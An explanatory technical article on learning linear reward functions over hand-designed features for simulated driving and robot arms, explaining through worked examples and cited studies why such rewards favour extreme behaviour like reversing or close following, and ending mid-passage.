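# Extreme behaviour from linear rewards learned over hand-designed features in driving and robot manipulation

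## How a linear reward is learned from comparisons and demonstrations

A reward function is a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. Planning software searches for the movements with the highest score, so the robot's behaviour depends largely on the formula. Engineers find such formulas hard to write because people who recognise good driving on sight can seldom score it numerically. In reward learning, a program works out a reward function that fits examples or judgements of behaviour supplied by people.

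Researchers use a simple formula, the linear reward, for many robot tasks. An engineer lists a few measurements that should matter, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and the program learns only how much weight to give each one. The method needs little data and its result is easy to read. A known weakness is that the behaviour with the highest learned score is sometimes one nobody wanted. For example, a car may drive too close to another or go backwards, and a robot arm may press straight down to the table or never reach for its goal.

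### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is a starting state followed by the states and actions at each time step. A feature is a number computed from the robot's state or trajectory. It is hand-designed if an engineer wrote its formula before learning began. Most features have a value at every time step, and the program sums or averages those values along the trajectory. Others describe the trajectory as a whole, such as the closest the car came to another vehicle. Φ(ξ) is the list of all feature values for a trajectory.

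Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. The linear reward is the weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … 

Suppose a car's reward has two features, speed and closeness to other cars, with weights 0.6 and −0.8. A trajectory with speed 0.9 and closeness 0.5 scores 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14. A slower trajectory, with speed 0.7 and closeness 0.1, scores higher, at 0.42 − 0.08 = 0.34.

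Doubling both weights doubles both scores and leaves the winner unchanged, because only the proportions between the weights affect which trajectory scores higher. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) gives this as the reason for limiting the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to at most 1. Without some limit, the program would have to search through endless copies of the same preferences at different scales.

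### The learning loop

Most of this work builds on the method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). A person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The method uses comparisons because people find them easier than demonstrating or scoring a motion, and have trouble doing either for an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the steps in full.

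At the start, every weight vector within the length limit is equally likely. The program shows two trajectories, A and B, which begin from the same situation and face the same movements by other cars. The person picks one. A logistic choice model links that answer to the weights:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. If A is ahead by 1, it is 0.73, and if A is ahead by 3, it is 0.95. The model therefore allows for mistakes and makes them most likely when the rewards are nearly equal. The length of the weight vector also affects how consistent the predicted answers are, because a longer vector in the same direction makes the reward gaps larger.

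The program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each weight vector, multiplying it by the probability of the person's answer under that vector. Each comparison divides the space of weights with a plane through the centre. Vectors on the side that disagrees with the answer become less probable, but they are not ruled out, because the person may have made a mistake. Since the resulting distribution has no convenient formula, the program works with a sample from it. Bıyık and Sadigh drew 1,000 vectors.

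Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the choice of the next question matters a good deal. Sadigh's rule, volume removal, is to ask about the pair whose answer will eliminate the most probability whichever option the person chooses. In practice, this is a pair that splits the current sample of weight vectors evenly. Sadigh proved that, ignoring sampling and optimisation errors, choosing questions one at a time in this way removes 95% of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, but needs about three times as many questions as that strategy.

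The volume removed is an imperfect measure of how much the program learns, however. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a pair of identical trajectories is also an optimal question under volume removal. The question scores well because the program cannot predict the answer, but the answer reveals nothing. The paper's replacement for volume removal, information gain, takes the program's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty the person would have in giving it. For two identical trajectories, these uncertainties are equal, so the information gain is zero. Participants answered both kinds of question in two simulated tasks and with a physical Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm), and rated the information-gain questions as easier.

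Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, form each question by choosing two weight vectors that are both probable and far apart, then showing the best trajectory under each. Volume removal and information gain, by contrast, do not require the trajectories shown to be good. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that a robot in an offline training phase can show bad trajectories because the answer is useful. A bizarre manoeuvre in a question is therefore not by itself evidence of a bad learned reward.

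When the questions end, the program typically averages the remaining weight vectors and passes the resulting reward to an optimiser. For simulated cars, this is usually a search over steering and acceleration that increases the reward step by step. The search can stop at a local maximum, so Katz and colleagues ran theirs from ten random starting points for each trajectory they showed. For the Fetch arm, Bıyık and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improved the robot's behaviour by trial and error in simulation before they ran it on the physical machine. In both cases the optimiser searches far more trajectories than the person saw, and it relies on the weighted sum to score all of them correctly.

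### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a full trajectory that a person produces to show the task, for instance by steering the robot from a keyboard. The usual model makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(ξ) = exp(β × R(ξ)) / (the sum of exp(β × R) over all possible trajectories)

The number β sets how closely the model expects the person to follow the reward. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain that the person acts at random when β = 0 and becomes a perfect optimiser as β grows without limit. (They use costs instead of rewards, so their formula has a minus sign.) Between these extremes, β determines how much a difference in reward changes the relative probability of two trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues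 set it to 0.02 for demonstrations, so a trajectory with 10 more units of reward than another is only about 1.2 times as likely. Researchers normally fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it from the person's input to judge whether the robot's features can explain that input.

The comparison model is a special case of the demonstration model. If the only possible trajectories are the two being compared and β is 1, the exponential formula becomes the logistic one.

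For demonstrations, the sum in the denominator covers every movement the robot could make, and no program can compute it exactly for continuous motion. Bıyık and colleagues leave this sum out of the formula for their starting distribution. This keeps the calculation simple, but it also favours weights that point in the direction of the demonstration's feature values, whether or not the person could easily have produced higher ones.

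In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons gave weights as accurate as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, and as accurate as 20 alone with a simulated Fetch arm. With the arm, starting from three demonstrations gave worse results than starting from one, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations there. Poor demonstrations concentrate the distribution in the wrong place, and later comparisons have to correct this.

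### The driving simulator and the arm

Much of the evidence on learned driving rewards comes from one small simulator, which shows a straight three-lane road from above. Sadigh's version treats the car as a point with a position, a heading and a speed. Steering turns the heading at a rate proportional to speed, the accelerator changes the speed, and friction reduces it. The equations allow negative speeds, so the car can reverse. In Katz and colleagues' scenario, the learned reward controls one car, while a second car follows a fixed path from the right lane into the middle one.

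Sadigh's original experiments used five features, with separate ones for the road edge and the lane. Bıyık and Sadigh reduced these to four, and later studies kept them with small variations:

| Feature | Value at each time step | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | exp(−30 d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre | the car is on a lane centre |
| Speed | −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed | the speed is exactly 1 |
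| Heading | sin θ, where θ = 90° points along the road | the car points straight ahead |
| Collision avoidance | −exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)), where Δx and Δy are the gaps to the other car across and along the road | the other car is far away |

The feature signs here follow Katz and colleagues, who designed every feature so that higher is better and allowed only weights of zero or more. Bıyık's thesis writes the speed and collision features without the leading minus, so sensible driving needs negative weights on those two. Interpreting a learned weight therefore requires knowing which convention was used.

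The lane formula in the table comes from Bıyık's thesis because the one in Katz and colleagues' paper appears to contain a misprint. Their formula is the exponential of the squared distance to the nearest lane centre, with no minus sign. As printed, it is lowest on a lane centre and rises as the car drifts away, so a positive weight would reward leaving the lane. That contradicts their statement that higher values are better and fits badly with their remark that the features can produce reasonable driving. Bıyık's formula matches the description, since it equals 1 on a lane centre, about 0.8 halfway between two centres (which are 0.17 units apart), and almost zero well off the road.

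Feature lists for robot arms are similarly short. In a typical household task, where the arm carries a cup across a table, the features are efficiency (how direct the motion is), distance to the table and distance to a laptop that the cup should stay away from. For their Fetch arm, Bıyık and colleagues used the gripper's average distance to a goal, its average height above the table and its average distance to a box-shaped obstacle. Bıyık's thesis converts each of these distances using exp(−distance), which is 1 at contact and shrinks towards zero as the distance grows.

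### Why researchers chose linear rewards, and how they score them

Linear rewards over a few features are used mainly because they require fewer answers from people. With four features, the program has four numbers to learn, and a few dozen comparisons can narrow them down considerably. Bıyık and Sadigh report sensible simulated driving after about 70. Bıyık's thesis acknowledges that the method depends on having few weights. Keeping a full distribution over the weights is practical only when there are few of them, and without a trustworthy distribution the program has no reliable way to choose the next question. Neural networks can represent richer rewards, but they need more data and often give unreliable estimates of their own uncertainty.

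The second reason is that people can inspect the learned weights. A large positive weight on lane keeping and a small one on speed describe a driver who cares more about staying in the lane than about going fast. Weights can be compared this way only if the features have similar scales, since a feature whose values are a thousand times smaller needs a weight a thousand times larger to have the same effect. In Katz and colleagues' study, the hand-designed features, averaged over a trajectory, never exceed 1 in magnitude, and the researchers chose an output function for their neural network that keeps its learned feature within a similar range.

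To test a learning algorithm in simulation, researchers usually replace the person with a program that holds a hidden set of true weights and answers comparisons according to them. They then measure the angle between learned and true weights. The score is the cosine of that angle:

m = (w · w_true) / (|w| × |w_true|)

Sadigh averages the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights over the distribution of learned weights. The average starts at 0, when every direction is equally likely, and approaches 1 as the learned weights come to point in the same direction as the true ones.

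The score is a fair test of how quickly an algorithm finds the right weights, provided that right weights exist. In the simulation they always do, because the simulated person's reward is a weighted sum of the same features the robot has. This person never cares about anything missing from the list or wants a feature to have a different formula. The true reward therefore always lies inside the robot's hypothesis space, the set of all rewards it can represent. An algorithm can score close to 1 in such a test and still be unable to represent what a real passenger wants.

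The score can be high even when a learned weight has the wrong sign. For example, if the true weights are 0.99 and 0.1 and the learned weights are 0.99 and −0.1, the score is 0.98. Whether this error matters depends on how much the optimiser can change the second feature.

With real people, there are no true weights to compare the learned weights against, so researchers measure something else. Sadigh asked participants to rate driving produced by the weights learned for them and by deliberately altered weights. Katz and colleagues had each participant answer 75 further comparisons and counted how many answers the learned reward predicted.

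## Choosing the features: why a linear reward favours extremes

Before anyone answers a comparison, the engineer's feature list has already determined which trajectories can be optimal under some set of weights. Often no weights make a sensible middle course optimal, in which case the robot will not choose it however carefully people answer. Katz and colleagues split the engineer's problem into three parts: covering what a given user cares about, telling one user's tastes from another's, and finding the right mathematical form for each feature. Choosing the wrong form and leaving out something the user cares about both lead to extreme behaviour, but through different mechanisms.

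### Trajectories as points in feature space

Every trajectory the robot could follow can be drawn as a point on a plot with one axis per feature. Suppose a car is near another vehicle, its features are progress and clearance, and only four manoeuvres are possible:

| Manoeuvre | Progress | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hang back | 0 | 1.0 |
| Crawl alongside | 0 | 0 |
| Pass with moderate room | 0.4 | 0.4 |

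The passenger wants the last one, the moderate pass, but no choice of weights makes it the best option. If both weights are positive, it scores 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂. Squeezing past and hanging back score 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ on average, so at least one of them scores higher. If both weights are negative, crawling alongside scores highest, at zero. If only one weight is positive, the manoeuvre with the most of that feature scores highest.

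The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Trajectories with equal reward lie on a straight line (or a flat plane, with more features). Raising the reward slides that line across the plot in the direction of the weights, and the last place it touches the hull always includes a corner. Any point strictly inside the hull is a weighted average of corners. The moderate pass, for example, is 40% squeezing past, 40% hanging back and 20% crawling. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the moderate pass's reward is the same average of those three rewards, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Some corner therefore always does at least as well as a point inside the hull, and strictly better unless every weight is zero.

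A trajectory on the straight edge between two corners can earn the same reward as both, but it cannot earn more than both. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that, for a finite set of points, the directions that produce a tie have measure zero, so a randomly chosen direction will almost never produce one. The paper is about value functions (the long-run reward a policy earns from each state), but the argument needs only a finite set of points.

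A compromise can be a corner of the hull. If the moderate pass scored 0.6 on both features, it would be a corner, and it would have the highest reward whenever neither weight was more than 1.5 times the other. Whether this happens depends on how much of each feature the robot can get at once. Multi-objective optimisation describes this with the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. A weighted sum can pick out a compromise where the front bulges outward, but not where it bends inward. In a test case in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), a balanced solution exists at about 0.562 on both criteria, yet the weighted sum selects only the two ends of the front.

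Inward bends appear in very simple robot problems. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) planned paths around two fixed obstacles, trading path length against distance from the nearest obstacle. The weighted sum found only a small subset of the worthwhile paths, and no choice of weights produced the intermediate trade-offs. This happened because the obstacles divide the possible routes into separate families, depending on which side the robot passes, which makes closeness to obstacles a non-convex objective.

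Wilde and colleagues propose scoring each path by its largest weighted cost instead of the sum. This can reach every point on the Pareto front with the same number of weights, but finding the best path becomes NP-hard when the robot plans over a graph of discrete positions. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate search to cut the running time by one to two orders of magnitude. It also proves that, with n objectives and the same weights, the largest weighted cost of the path chosen by the weighted sum is at most n times that of the best path. The worst case arises when the whole front bends inward and the best path is in the middle.

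*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in a reward learned for a physical Fetch robot arm. The robot played a form of mini-golf in which the only features were shot speed and shot angle. A linear reward could favour hitting harder or softer, and further left or right, so the best shot always landed near a corner of the reachable area. The reward could never rank a target near the middle highest.

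### A following distance that no weight can express

A smaller example shows what the learning program does with such a preference. A car's reward has one feature, g/50, where g is the gap in metres to the car in front. The gap ranges from 5 to 50 metres, so the feature ranges from 0.1 to 1. The hull is therefore a line segment, and its only corners are at gaps of 5 and 50 metres. The person likes a gap of 25 metres and, in two comparisons, prefers it to 5 metres and to 50 metres.

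The logistic choice model gives this pair of answers the joint probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4w)) × 1 / (1 + exp(0.5w))

The 0.4 and 0.5 are the differences in the feature between the gaps compared. Raising w makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The product peaks at 0.253, when w ≈ −0.49. A weight of zero, which treats each answer as a coin flip, gives 0.25. The best fit is therefore barely better than chance, and it gets one answer wrong, giving a probability of only 0.45 to choosing 25 metres over 5.

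The weight is negative, so the smallest gap scores highest and the optimiser picks 5 metres, which the person has explicitly rejected. Only the sign of the weight affects this choice. A program that starts by treating all weights between −1 and 1 as equally likely, then averages them after the two answers, gets a weight of about −0.016 instead of −0.49, but its optimiser also picks 5 metres.

Repeating the same two questions only narrows the program's estimate around −0.49. If the person gives each answer ten times, the joint probability becomes the tenth power of the original, which peaks at the same weight. The best weight does depend on the mix of questions. If the person compares 25 metres with 5 metres more than 1.25 times as often as with 50 metres, the best weight becomes positive and the optimiser chooses 50 metres, although the person's taste is unchanged. With 45 metres in place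 of 50, and equal numbers of answers, the best weight is exactly zero and every gap gets the same reward. A poor fit like this one also lowers the inferred confidence, β, which can serve as a warning.

The remedy is a second feature, −((g − 25)/25)², which is highest at 25 metres and falls away on both sides.

| Gap | g/50 | Reward with weight −0.49 on g/50 | −((g − 25)/25)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.1 | −0.049 | −0.64 |
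| 25 m | 0.5 | −0.245 | 0 |
| 50 m | 1.0 | −0.490 | −1 |

Both answers are now evidence for a positive weight on the new feature. With the length of the weight vector limited to 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on that feature, and the joint probability of the two answers rises to 0.48. The optimiser then chooses a gap within five centimetres of 25 metres. Plotted by their two feature values, the possible gaps form an arch with 25 metres at the top. Every point on the arch is an extreme point of its convex hull, so every gap from 5 to 50 metres is the best choice under some pair of weights.

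### Monotone and peaked features

The feature g/50 is monotone, meaning it only rises as the gap grows. The added feature is peaked, meaning it is highest at a chosen middle value. A linear reward pushes towards extremes of the features in both cases, but an extreme of a peaked feature can be ordinary behaviour. For example, the simulator's speed feature, −(v − 1)², is highest when the car drives at its target speed.

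Driving studies usually mix monotone and peaked features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven features, including a monotone one that increases with speed, a peaked one for distance to the lane centre, and one that only discourages reversing. Some weightings of these features still favoured crashing, and the researchers filtered them out before generating trajectories to show people.

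A peaked feature requires the engineer to know where the peak belongs. Its weight determines how strongly the car holds to the target but doesn't change the target. Bıyık notes that a speed feature measured as deviation from the maximum allowed speed can easily be adapted to the type of road, but adapting it still means changing the formula. In the following-gap example, someone who likes 30 metres would still get 25 if the peaked feature were the only one. Keeping the monotone feature alongside it solves this. With weight w₁ on g/50 and a positive weight w₂ on the peaked feature, the best gap within the allowed range is 25 + 6.25 × w₁/w₂ metres, so a ratio of 0.8 gives 30. The engineer's guess of 25 then only has to be roughly right, because the comparisons can correct it.

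Two monotone features can also produce a moderate optimum if one of them levels off. For a gap of g metres, take −exp(−g/10), which rises quickly at short gaps and hardly at all at long ones, and −g/50, which falls steadily as the car drops further behind. The best gap is 25 metres when the first weight is about 2.4 times the second. The simulator's collision-avoidance feature levels off similarly as the other car gets further away.

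The sign of the weight matters as much as the shape of the feature. A negative weight on −(v − 1)² rewards driving as far from the target speed as possible, which could mean driving in reverse. Katz and colleagues prevent this by banning negative weights. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) adopt the same restriction by default, assuming that the engineer has oriented each measurement so that larger is better. A following gap cannot be oriented that way because people dislike gaps that are too small or too large, so the feature needs a different shape before the restriction makes sense.

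A linear reward therefore depends heavily on the constants inside the feature formulas. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a model that can fit curved relationships, and gave it simple driving features such as speed and distance to the other car. They remark that they did not need to fine-tune the feature parameters, in contrast to what previous work reported. This reflects their own experience rather than a measurement of how much tuning linear rewards need, but the arithmetic supports it. The lane-keeping feature, exp(−30d²), makes leaving the road about five times as bad as straddling two lanes, whatever weight the program learns, because the weight multiplies both losses equally. If the constant were 300 instead of 30, straddling would be nearly as bad as leaving the road.

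### Quantities that no feature measures

Better-shaped features do not help if a quantity is missing from the feature list. The reward does not depend on that quantity, so the optimiser will reduce it by any amount if doing so raises the reward even slightly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad this can get under certain conditions. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. A constraint limits what is feasible, and increasing any attribute leaves less available for the others. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot's proxy objective depends on only some of the attributes and strictly increases with each of those. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually maximises the proxy.

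Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above its bound, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed room to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state could not have been final.

Hitting a lower bound may be harmless if the bound is not very low. The second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for it to become disastrous. For any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy of the kind described and any level of utility, however low, optimisation drives the person's utility down to that level or below, provided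 the lower bound of some missing attribute is low enough. The condition is met, for example, when utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, each attribute brings diminishing returns that shrink towards zero, and each attribute uses up room under the constraint at no less than some minimum rate.

A two-attribute case shows how much depends on the lower bound. Let p be a car's progress and q the room it leaves to other vehicles, with p + q at most 2, and let the passenger's utility be (1 − e⁻ᵖ) + (1 − e⁻ᵠ). The best state is p = q = 1, with a utility of 1.26. If the proxy counts only p, the car lowers q as far as it will go:

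| Lower bound on q | Final p | Passenger's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.77 |
| −3 | 5 | −18.1 |

How far this result applies to the robots here depends on the features. A linear reward with positive weights on monotone features meets the theorem's condition on the proxy. Peaked features reduce the incentive to sacrifice other things, because once a car is at its target speed, no sacrifice can raise that feature further. When goals don't compete, as when a car can leave more room without making less progress, optimising the reward favours neither removing that room nor preserving it.

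Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot can hold every missing attribute at its starting value, following a suitable proxy no longer makes things worse for the person, but this is difficult when nobody has listed what is missing. Or the person can revise the proxy as the robot works, including the attributes that matter most at each revision. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between revisions, and if the attributes do not all matter equally.

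In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study a learner with a linear reward that has only some of the features in the true reward. They measure the potential harm by what they call teaching risk. When features are simply missing, the teaching risk is the length of the part of the true weight vector that belongs to the missing features. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.6 and the learner lacks the second feature, the risk is 0.6. Whenever the risk is above zero, the best behaviour under the true reward is suboptimal under every weighting the learner can form.

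That result assumes that the achievable feature values form a region with a smooth boundary, so that each point on the boundary is best for only one direction of weights. If the region has corners, the same corner can stay best over a range of weights, so leaving out a minor feature may not change which point is best.

The problem remains even when the demonstrations are good. In one of Haug and colleagues' examples, a robot moves along a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, but its only feature is whether the robot is in the central cell. An expert demonstrates going to the right-hand end. Going to the left-hand end produces the same feature values, so the robot can match the demonstration's feature values perfectly and still finish in the cell with the lowest reward.

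### Deciding what to measure

Adding features to prevent one extreme can introduce others, particularly when the new features describe how the engineer thinks the robot should act instead of what it should achieve. Adding such terms is known as reward shaping. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and finds shaping in 13 of their reward functions. It distinguishes shaping terms from real goals by the effect of optimising them strongly. Trading one real goal for another can leave the passenger better off overall, whereas a policy can earn more shaping reward while its overall performance falls.

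*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hand-written reward for staying near the lane centre. This reward helps a car learn to keep to the road, but when combined with safety rewards, it can leave the car stuck behind other vehicles at low speed. The survey treats this as a local optimum, so the search may contribute to the problem as much as the reward does.

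In Shi and Knox's procedure, the engineer first lists objectives for the task and asks why each one matters until reaching a fundamental objective. For example, "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The engineer then chooses a way to measure each fundamental objective, such as peak acceleration or a passenger's satisfaction score. If the robot could exploit one measure, Shi and Knox recommend using several that can all be satisfied together only by behaviour close to the real objective. They keep the reward linear and put any curvature into the features. Their paper covers process and theory, so it does not establish whether engineers who follow these steps miss fewer features.

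### Summing, averaging and scaling

A measurement can be turned into one number per trajectory by taking its sum or average, or its final or maximum value. For a simulated lunar lander, Bıyık and Sadigh used the final distance to the landing pad, the final vertical speed, the total rotation and the path length. For a simulated robot that tosses a ball, they used the maximum height and horizontal range. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a more recent paper on learning from comparisons, sums each feature over the trajectory, whether an engineer wrote the feature, a program learned it or a language model supplied it.

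Penalising a feature's average instead of its maximum can reverse the ranking of two trajectories. Suppose one car comes dangerously close to another for one step out of 50, with a closeness of 1, and keeps well clear the rest of the time. A second car stays at a closeness of 0.1 throughout. Average closeness is 0.02 for the first car and 0.1 for the second, so the first car scores better if the reward penalises the average and worse if it penalises the maximum.

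With peaked features, it also matters whether the engineer averages before or after applying the formula. A car that spends half its time stationary and half at speed 2 has an average speed of 1. If the engineer averages the speed first and then applies −(v − 1)², this stop-start driving gets a perfect score of zero. If the engineer applies the formula at each step and then averages the results, the score is −1.

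Summing a feature over time steps and averaging it give the same ranking of trajectories of equal duration. When durations vary, summing a feature that is always positive, such as lane keeping, rewards the robot for taking longer, while summing one that is never positive, such as −(v − 1)², encourages it to finish early.

The scale of a feature also matters, though its effect is less visible. A larger weight can make up for small feature values, but the length of the weight vector is limited. If the engineer divided the following gap by 5,000 instead of 50, gaps of 25 and 50 metres would differ in reward by only 0.005, even at the largest permitted weight. The choice model would then give each gap a probability of about 0.5 of being preferred, so the program could learn almost nothing from the person's answer. Keeping all features on a similar scale, as Katz and colleagues do, avoids this.

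## Checking the behaviour: what learned rewards did in driving

To find out what kind of driving a learned reward favours, someone has to optimise the reward and watch the car. Much of the strange driving in this literature instead appeared in people's answers, in the trajectories a program showed them, in demonstrations, or under a reward that an engineer wrote by hand. Only one of the cases described here, a car that began by reversing, comes from optimising a linear reward learned from a person.

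### Two people who tolerated collisions

Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 questions each in the driving simulator, in batches of ten, using the four features for lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. They had drawn 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance. For each batch, the program took the 200 pairs whose answers were hardest to predict, then repeatedly found the two most similar pairs and discarded the less informative one until ten remained. The procedure does not favour good driving, so a participant could easily face a choice between two bad drives.

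Most participants ended up with similar weights, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to the task being mainly about ordinary driving. Of the two exceptions, one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other saw some of the collisions as near misses and found them acceptable if the car kept up its speed. After 150 answers, the estimates of these two people's weights were still less certain than those for the others. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest that the difference may reflect a more aggressive driving style. The tolerance for collisions appeared in the answers and in the weights fitted to them, but they do not report how a car drives when it optimises either person's reward.

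Preferring a collision to leaving the road does not necessarily produce a car that crashes. Take the simulator's lane and collision formulas, as given earlier, at a single time step. The other car is in the middle lane, and the robot's car is level with it:

| Position of the robot's car | Lane keeping | Collision avoidance | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping the other car | 1 | −1 | 0 |
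| In the next lane | 1 | −0.82 | 0.18 |
| Off the road, 0.3 units past the outer lane centre | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.15 |

With equal weights, a collision scores higher than leaving the road, which matches the first person's answers. Moving to the next lane scores higher than both. It scores higher than a collision under any positive collision weight, because it has the same lane-keeping value and more clearance.

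The opposite mistake is easier to produce. If the collision weight is more than about 1.5 times the lane weight, leaving the road scores highest of the three. A full lane of separation removes only 18% of the collision penalty. Braking would normally be better, since dropping back one unit of distance in the same lane cuts the penalty from 1 to 0.05.

The same gradual fading matters for the person who accepted near misses. Because the feature changes smoothly with distance and doesn't jump when the cars touch, no weight on it can represent someone who minds contact a great deal but a narrow miss hardly at all.

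Bıyık and Sadigh did optimise learned rewards in one scenario, and found that the driving became safe and sensible after 70 questions, or seven batches. However, they fixed the car's forward speed and let the optimiser choose only the steering, so the car could not reverse, brake too late or break a speed limit. The speed feature also had the same value for every trajectory, so even a badly wrong speed weight would not have affected the result. The test therefore supports only the learned trade-off between keeping to the lane, pointing straight ahead and steering around another car.

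### A learned reward that made the car reverse

Katz and colleagues let the optimiser control speed as well. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, and the program fitted weights to the four hand-designed features. For each driver, the researchers then chose the trajectory with the highest learned reward out of 10,000 candidates. Fourteen of the fifteen trajectories were almost identical.

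Katz and colleagues report that Sadigh and colleagues also saw safe driving in the original version of the experiment, but that one participant's best trajectory was hard to tell from another's. People may agree about how to drive in this scene. The features also make similar trajectories likely, because the engineer has already fixed the ideal speed, lane position and heading. Many different weightings produce much the same driving, so a sensible trajectory is weak evidence that the program has found the right weights.

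The exception was user 13, whose car started by moving backwards. Katz and colleagues found that this person had chosen many backward trajectories. The behaviour appeared in the drive optimised for a linear reward learned over hand-designed features alone.

No allowed weight could have rewarded the reversing directly. Katz and colleagues allowed only weights of zero or more, and the speed feature, −(v − 1)², falls from 0 at the target speed to −1 at a standstill and −2.25 when the car reverses at half the target speed. The heading feature depends only on where the car points, so a car that backs up in a straight line keeps its full value, and the lane feature doesn't change either. The only remaining feature that could favour reversing is collision avoidance, which improves as the car backs away from the other vehicle.

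A collision weight that was large compared with the speed weight therefore probably explains the behaviour, although Katz and colleagues do not give this person's weights. It would also explain why the car reversed only at the start. Once the gap is wide, the collision feature levels off, so reversing further gives up speed for little gain on that feature.

The questions provide some further evidence. Katz and colleagues' program showed only optimised trajectories, so any backward one was the best the optimiser could find under some permitted weighting. A few may have been search failures, but if one person saw enough backward trajectories to choose many of them, reversing is probably optimal under a fair range of weights.

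Katz and colleagues do not report why user 13 made these choices. Someone who truly prefers to back away from a merging car got the reward they wanted, and the only odd thing about the result is the preference. Someone who picked reversing because the alternative looked worse got a reward that overstates their caution. The trajectory looks the same either way, so an engineer would have to ask the person. (The study has a second unsafe trajectory, for user 3, but it came from a reward that also included a feature learned by a neural network.)

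### Crashes and reversing in the questions

Katz and colleagues also give an example of a question chosen only for the information it provides, using the information-gain rule. The question compares two trajectories. In the first, the car crashes repeatedly into the other vehicle, and in the second, it leaves the road and backs up until it is level with its starting point. Neither trajectory came from a learned reward. The pair scores well under this rule because the answer separates people who care most about collisions from people who care most about staying on the road.

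Katz and colleagues gave this example to explain why they chose their own questions differently. They wanted to learn finer details of each person's driving preferences and thought they could learn more of these from realistic trajectories.

Under the linear model, a person trades speed against clearance at the same rate in a pile-up as in ordinary traffic. A choice between two terrible drives is therefore as useful as any other for learning the reward, because it also applies to ordinary driving. Real people may be less consistent. For example, someone who would never normally reverse on a road might still choose reversing over a crash every time.

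Suppose, for example, that the program is choosing between two weightings of speed and collision avoidance. The balanced weighting puts 0.7 on each, and the cautious one puts 0.3 on speed and 0.9 on collision avoidance. The reversing trajectory is 0.8 worse than the crash on speed and 0.7 better on collision avoidance. Under the logistic choice model, the probability that the person picks reversing over the crash is 0.48 with the balanced weighting and 0.60 with the cautious one.

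Each choice of reversing multiplies the odds of the cautious weighting by 1.24, so ten such choices multiply them by about 8. Together they count as strong evidence that the person will give up a lot of speed for a little clearance, although the person has only said that crashing is worse than backing up. A few bizarre questions do little harm, but many could push the weights towards the kind of reward that user 13 ended up with.

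Sadigh and colleagues had already observed that the learned reward depends strongly on the situations and trajectories people see during training, and gave this as a reason for having the program design its questions. It is also a reason to check those questions. Katz and colleagues showed people only optimised trajectories, which removes most of the wild driving, but some remains because some weightings themselves favour crashing or reversing.

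### Aggressive driving in the demonstrations

Tailgating is sometimes what the teacher demonstrated. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) deliberately taught a simulated car three driving styles, using sixteen 13-second examples of human driving. The aggressive driver cut off other cars, the evasive driver went fast but kept plenty of clearance, and the tailgater followed other cars closely. The features were speed, distance from the lane centres, and bell-shaped bumps covering the areas in front of, behind and beside each other car.

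The researchers compared the learned driving with human demonstrations that they had kept out of the training data and that started from the same positions. "Close" here means within two car lengths:

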